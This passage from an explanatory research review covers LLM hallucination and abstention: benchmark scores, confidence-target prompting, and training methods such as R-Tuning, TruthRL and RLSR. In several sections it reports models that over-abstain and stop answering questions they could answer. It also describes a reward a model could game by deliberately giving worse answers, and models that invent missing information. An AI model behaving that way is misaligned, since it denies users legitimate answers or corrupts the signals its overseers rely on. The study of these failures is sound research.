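| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 69% | 22% | 90% | 24% |

Coverage in this table is slightly too low because it doesn't count partially correct answers. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, these seem to make up about 4% of the questions, since Jackson and colleagues report that the most cautious model attempted 42%.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it is a poor guide to how far to trust an answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 had the same joint error rate, but Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower because it failed to answer many more questions correctly. More than half of the answers Haiku gave were wrong. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero, and the lowest rate in August 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

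The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains from ten, which are roughly Claude Fable 5.1's results. If it learns the answer to one of those ten, it still makes 22 errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, or from 69% to 71%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this benchmark a 10% weight and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. The extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.11 for hallucination, slightly lowering the model's overall score.

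### The leading models in November 2026

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the rise from 43 for Claude Fable 5 to 46 for Claude Fable 5.1 does not show that the newer model is better.

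Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first at the start of November 2026, with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy was therefore 0.65/1.11, or 59%, from the formula (index + h)/(1 + h), where h is the hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48. Its accuracy at the setting that scored 48 was no higher than 66%, so its selective risk was at most about 22%. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked third on the index but had the highest accuracy.

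The ranking of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Carbon answered 63% of the questions and got 7% of those answers wrong, while Fable 5.1 answered 90% and got 24% wrong. Fable 5.1 would lead by 68 to 59 with no penalty, but the two would be about level, at 57 and 56, with the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2.

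These comparisons assume that both models would behave the same way under a different penalty. Each model has only one operating point here, so the figures also don't show which has the better confidence ranking. Fable 5.1 might do as well as Carbon if it withheld its least confident answers, or its confidence may be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Both selective risks were measured on questions chosen to be hard, and would probably be lower on everyday ones.

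### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer directly. The questions come from 20 datasets and cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, the user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

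The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Abstention here includes giving caveats and pointing out missing information. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in recall between models mean little.

Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1-32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such models are strongest. The unanswerable questions in these subjects included ordinary test problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, and the models often invented the missing numbers.

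Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers teaches models to always answer. Results from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each training stage, fit this explanation. Its abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

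*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, but the low error rate of Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a later model can abstain often, at least on questions of fact.

### Telling models the penalty

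Confidence targets work as intended only if models adjust to them. In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. This happens when a model's selective accuracy is below the target, so more than 25% of the answers they gave were wrong at the 75% target and more than 10% at the 90% target.

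*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds a similar failure under large penalties. The models' stated confidence was often informative, and abstaining whenever it fell below the right threshold would have raised their scores. The models did not do this, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the number from the effect of the wording. He tested 12 versions of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. Each prompt stated the target and the points for abstaining. Half of the prompts also had a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". For comparison, Moon applied the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated P(True) score. These are the average shares of questions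 on which the system abstained:

| Method | Target 50% | Target 75% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in the prompt | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule plus the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Threshold applied outside the model | 54% | 83% | 96% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, whereas raising the target from 50% to 90% never increased it. With the line in place, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions, and raising the target increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the target did. At a target of 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

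If a model follows the rule and its beliefs stay fixed, it can't decline a question at a 50% target but answer it at 90%. For one of the 12 versions, about 40% of the questions had at least one such inconsistency across five targets.

To test whether small models' only problem is estimating how likely they are to be right, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer if the target is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following it exactly). A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but the target still had almost no effect on when it abstained in the main test.

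Wording also affects abstention when models can look at evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes tests in which the conversation already contained a claimed answer that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. When the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant, the abstention rate of Google's Gemma was 32 points lower than with no claim. When a user insisted on the claim, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss was 41 points higher. Some of that increase may come from the request itself, since the user was asking the model to confirm something it could not confirm.

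When the threshold is applied outside the model, the system answers fewer questions as the target rises, whatever the wording. At a target of 50%, this method scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line for all 12 versions, mainly because the system answered many more questions. At 75%, the average difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These results depended on calibrating P(True) with labelled answers from the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system scored worse at the 75% target than if it had always abstained.

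## Training models to abstain, 2023–2026

A filter can withhold a model's wrong answers but can't correct them, and stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt often has little effect on when a model abstains. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried training the model itself. Some methods teach it to say "I don't know", while others teach it to give a more useful confidence score, which is compared with a threshold outside the model to determine whether to answer.

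### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blamed many false statements on fine-tuning, the stage at which a model that has already absorbed a large body of text learns from example questions and answers. If every example has an answer, including facts that the model never absorbed, it learns to guess. They changed the examples in two steps:

1. The model answers each training question once, and a program compares its answer with the reference.
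2. The program adds a line to the reference answer. The line is "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

After training, the model answers a question and then says whether it is sure. The probability of "sure", combined with the probability of the answer, gives a confidence score. (In another version, an expression of uncertainty replaces the reference answer.)

Average precision averages selective accuracy down the ranked list of answers. On MMLU subjects it had trained on, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9% on this measure when trained to abstain, against 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. On types of factual question from the ParaRel dataset that it had not trained on, it scored 77.3% and 64.1%. These gaps are large partly because ordinary fine-tuning worked worse on this model than on the 7-billion-parameter version. With the two smaller models, the differences were under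 four points and sometimes favored ordinary fine-tuning.

The labels are also rough, because a single attempt decides the label by chance when a model gets a question right half the time. A variant draws ten answers to each question and marks as unsure the half of the questions whose answers vary most. This variant generally ranked answers better.

### Rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors

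Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without labels for which questions it can answer. The model generates several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, five wrong and three "I don't know". If abstentions and errors both earn −1, all eight score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, abstentions earn 0 and the average is −0.625, so training makes abstentions more likely. In general, an abstention scores above the group's average when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches Chow's rule with a threshold of 50%.

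The TruthRL researchers argue that a model that gets fewer questions right but reliably abstains when unsure is far more trustworthy than a more accurate one that often makes things up. In their view, training for accuracy alone destroys a model's ability to express doubt, whereas training with their reward teaches it to recognize the limits of its knowledge. Those limits change during training, so labels collected beforehand go out of date. When the researchers added such labels to TruthRL, its score (right answers minus wrong ones) fell from 37.2 to 32.7. Zhang, Diao and colleagues found that training a model to express uncertainty worked better than filtering its answers at test time. Training also avoids the need to sample several answers for every new question.

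These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

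On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time. It also gave fewer wrong answers on datasets it had not trained on. On search-engine questions from outside its training data, answered without documents, it got 43.8% right, almost the same as with prompting alone, but reduced wrong answers from 49.2% to 30.9%.

The model trained for accuracy gave the most correct answers and almost never abstained. The table doesn't show how it would have compared with TruthRL if a filter had withheld the least confident quarter of its answers.

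### Training the confidence score

In a method called RLCR, Damani and colleagues reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. As Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe it, the model gives an answer and a confidence s between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = y − (s − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p².

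Without the first y, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for p = 0.4 and −0.09 for p = 0.1, so a model could raise its score by giving worse answers and admitting that they are bad. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does, because RLCR's expected reward, p², is almost flat near zero and so rewards a model little for improving its worst answers.

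Calibrated probabilities may still rank answers poorly, so other researchers have trained models to improve the risk–coverage trade-off directly. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) presents ASPIRE, a method that first adapts a model to a task by training a small number of added parameters, then teaches it to judge answers it has sampled. ASPIRE was developed for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build selective prediction into fine-tuning and optimise performance on the inputs that the model answers. They report better abstention on trivia, common-sense and medical questions while accuracy remained high.

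Luo and colleagues turned AURC into a reward. Since confident errors add the most to AURC, their method, RLSR, gives confident answers more weight. It pools about 1,500 responses from a training batch and ranks them by stated confidence. If r is a response's rank counted from the least confident of N, its weight is

w = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

A right answer earns +w and a wrong one −w. With ten responses, the weight w falls from 2.93 for the most confident to 0.10 for the least confident. AURC gives no reward for right answers, so the researchers added the +w reward to let the model learn from them too. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is w(2p − 1), so a model gains by raising its confidence in answers that are more likely right than wrong and lowering it in the rest.

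They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on questions of the same kind:

| Training | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| Accuracy only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

RLCR's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy, but RLSR's better separated right answers from wrong ones. To rule out differences in accuracy, Luo and colleagues compared only questions that all the trained models got right or all got wrong. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on the questions they got right and 0.52 on those they got wrong, while RLCR's was 0.45 and 0.39. RLSR's lead in AURC was smaller on maths problems, where it scored 0.24 and RLCR scored 0.26.

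Their medical test is weaker evidence. They set thresholds for 75% accuracy on exam questions, and report that on new questions RLSR met the target (78.9%) and RLCR missed it (72.2%). But RLSR answered only 3.0% of the 1,273 questions and RLCR only 1.4%. That works out to 30 right out of 38 for RLSR and 13 out of 18 for RLCR, so one more right answer would have put RLCR above the target.

### One operating point

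If a method trains a confidence score, users can still choose the threshold after training. A model trained with TruthRL either answers or says "I don't know", so it has only one operating point. A hospital that wanted fewer errors would have to train another model with a different reward.

In theory, a higher reward for abstaining should make a model abstain more often. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. This threshold is 25% for a = −0.5 and 75% for a = 0.5. In the TruthRL researchers' own test, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 increased the abstention rate from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%.

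Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this control in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained three models on each of three question sets with the same three rewards. In eight of the nine cases, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. In a finer sweep, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, although a model should then abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the reward further changed little.

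Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, found that models trained with a fixed reward for expressing uncertainty went to opposite extremes. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and expressing uncertainty between 0.2 and 0.8. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B, which solved most of them, almost never abstained, while Llama-3.1-8B, which failed on most, abstained nearly 100% of the time when the reward for uncertainty was 0.5 or more. The reward explains some of this, since a model with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average by taking a certain 0.5. But Llama could solve 46% of the problems in one of the test sets before training, so it lost right answers by abstaining on everything.

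One method adjusts the reward for uncertainty during training, raising it when the model makes many errors and lowering it when the model already abstains often. Llama's selective accuracy on maths rose from 19% without this training to 28% with it, but the two figures come from different levels of coverage.

Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for such collapses. Let g be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, q the probability that its answer is right and λ the penalty for an error. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength β. In their analysis, the force on v is

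g(1 − g) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the original value of v. The first term in the brackets is the expected score from answering, and the last pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The factor g(1 − g) multiplies both. When g is 0.001, the whole force is about 250 times weaker than at g = 0.5. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal to start again, and the pull that should have kept it near the original model has faded too.

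This would do little harm if the model could adjust v separately for every question, because it would then stop answering only the questions it should decline. But questions share parameters. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and the penalty is 4.5. Answering earns 0.45 on average for the first half and −3.4 for the second. Abstaining more often on all questions then raises the average score, even though the model also withholds answers worth giving. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would earn 0.1 on average, so abstaining more often across the board would not raise the score.

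Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, measured across 500 of the easier questions, fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and kept refusing for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. They designed the mixture to cause this collapse and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

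They also found that a standard training step can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Many methods subtract the group's average from each score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The same arithmetic probably explains much of the sudden jump at −0.9. In a group of four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 whether its reward is −0.9 or 0, but none at −1.

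According to Che and colleagues, TruthRL avoided runaway abstention because its penalty was 1, so erasing the penalty's size made no difference, and because answering may not have lost points on its training questions. They instead have the model answer every question during training, train a separate confidence report, and apply the threshold only when the system is in use.

### Comparing methods at matched coverage

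A trained model with one operating point is hard to compare with a filter that can run at any coverage. TruthRL's lower error rate might come from better abstention decisions or only from answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues solved this by setting the filter's threshold so it answered the same share of questions as the trained model, then comparing selective risk.

They also split the difference in risk into two parts. Suppose an untrained model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After abstention training, it answers 70 and abstains on 30:

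| Before training | Right after training | Wrong after training | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 52 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 8 | 8 | 24 | 40 |

Training corrected eight answers and spoiled two, a net gain of six. The model also withheld 24 questions that it used to get wrong. So

selective risk = (40 − 6 − 24)/70 = 14.3%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues define "answering ability" as the net gain per answered question, here 6/70. Their "distinguishing ability", or rejection precision, is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong, here 24/30 or 80%. A filter on the untrained model with the same rejection precision would also withhold 24 wrong answers, but it can't correct any, so it would leave 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. In this example, the trained model's whole advantage over this filter comes from better answers.

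The real results were similar when researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, TruthRL's rejection precision was 84.3%. Filters on the untrained models, set to the same coverage, reached 59.5% with average token probability, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower risk than the semantic entropy filter, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answers were more accurate. Researchers had found the same pattern in image classifiers, where networks trained to reject improved because they classified better.

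The two parts of the split add up exactly, but they are not independent. In the example, the filter had 40 wrong answers it could withhold, while the trained model had already corrected eight of them and so had fewer to withhold. Equal rejection precision may therefore slightly understate how well TruthRL abstains.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If the advantage lies in the answers, one could train a model only for accuracy and add a filter afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then used either semantic entropy or a probe of the model's hidden states to decide which answers to release. The table gives selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model, averaged over the nine combinations:

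| Abstention training | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
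| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter applied to a model with no extra training. Accuracy training with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, the average difference was only 0.2 points.

Even the 1.5-point lead depends on one model. With the probe, risk was 5.1 points below TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and 0.3 points above it on the other two. The results are therefore better evidence that the probe matches TruthRL than that it beats it. Matching TruthRL is still useful, because the filter lets one model run at any coverage.

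Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but it often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. A new probe trained on the updated model was less affected, but it requires labelled answers and access to the hidden states.

Training to abstain may also have a benefit at low coverage that the averages do not show. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied a probe to the answers given by Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a probe at low coverage, but it did worse at higher coverage. It also can never answer more questions than TruthRL alone, because there is no answer to release when the model has said "I don't know".

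All these tests used short factual questions and models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model and each probe was tested on the same dataset it was trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't test one of TruthRL's claimed strengths, that the abstention learned with it carries over to new kinds of question.

### A learned selector and a change of dataset

Terven and colleagues did test a change of dataset. Besides the calibrated P(True) filter described earlier, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain, in four versions with three runs each. They also trained a separate selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, to judge answers from the unchanged original. Its training data were 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with each answer marked right or wrong.

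At a stated threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. These are averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with risk calculated from all the released answers together:

| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
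| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered 50% more questions than the filter, with a lower error rate. Most of the extra coverage came at a threshold of 0.85, where the filter released only two of 2,000 answers and the selector released about a fifth. Refitting the filter's calibration to the selector's training labels gave no improvement, so the gain came from learning to judge answers better.

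In reinforcement learning, Terven and colleagues tried larger groups of responses, training at several thresholds, and a penalty that depended on the threshold, but the effects varied between runs and none was clearly different from zero. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only two points, even in the version trained to respond to the threshold. One reason may be that when a group contains no abstentions, a higher threshold lowers every response's score equally, so the model learns nothing from the change.

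The two approaches can't be compared fairly because each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, about a quarter as many as the selector. Terven and colleagues say their results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. The selector's three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the other twelve runs.

On NQ-Open, every system scored worse than one that always abstained. The selector ranked answers better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 79% against 65%, but 46% of the answers it released at the 0.65 threshold were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. Exact matching accounts for part of these poor results. A person who reviewed 75 of the responses with help from ChatGPT found that 19 that exact matching had marked wrong were right. Correcting those labels raised the selector's score to −0.004, too close to zero to say whether answering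 was better or worse than abstaining.
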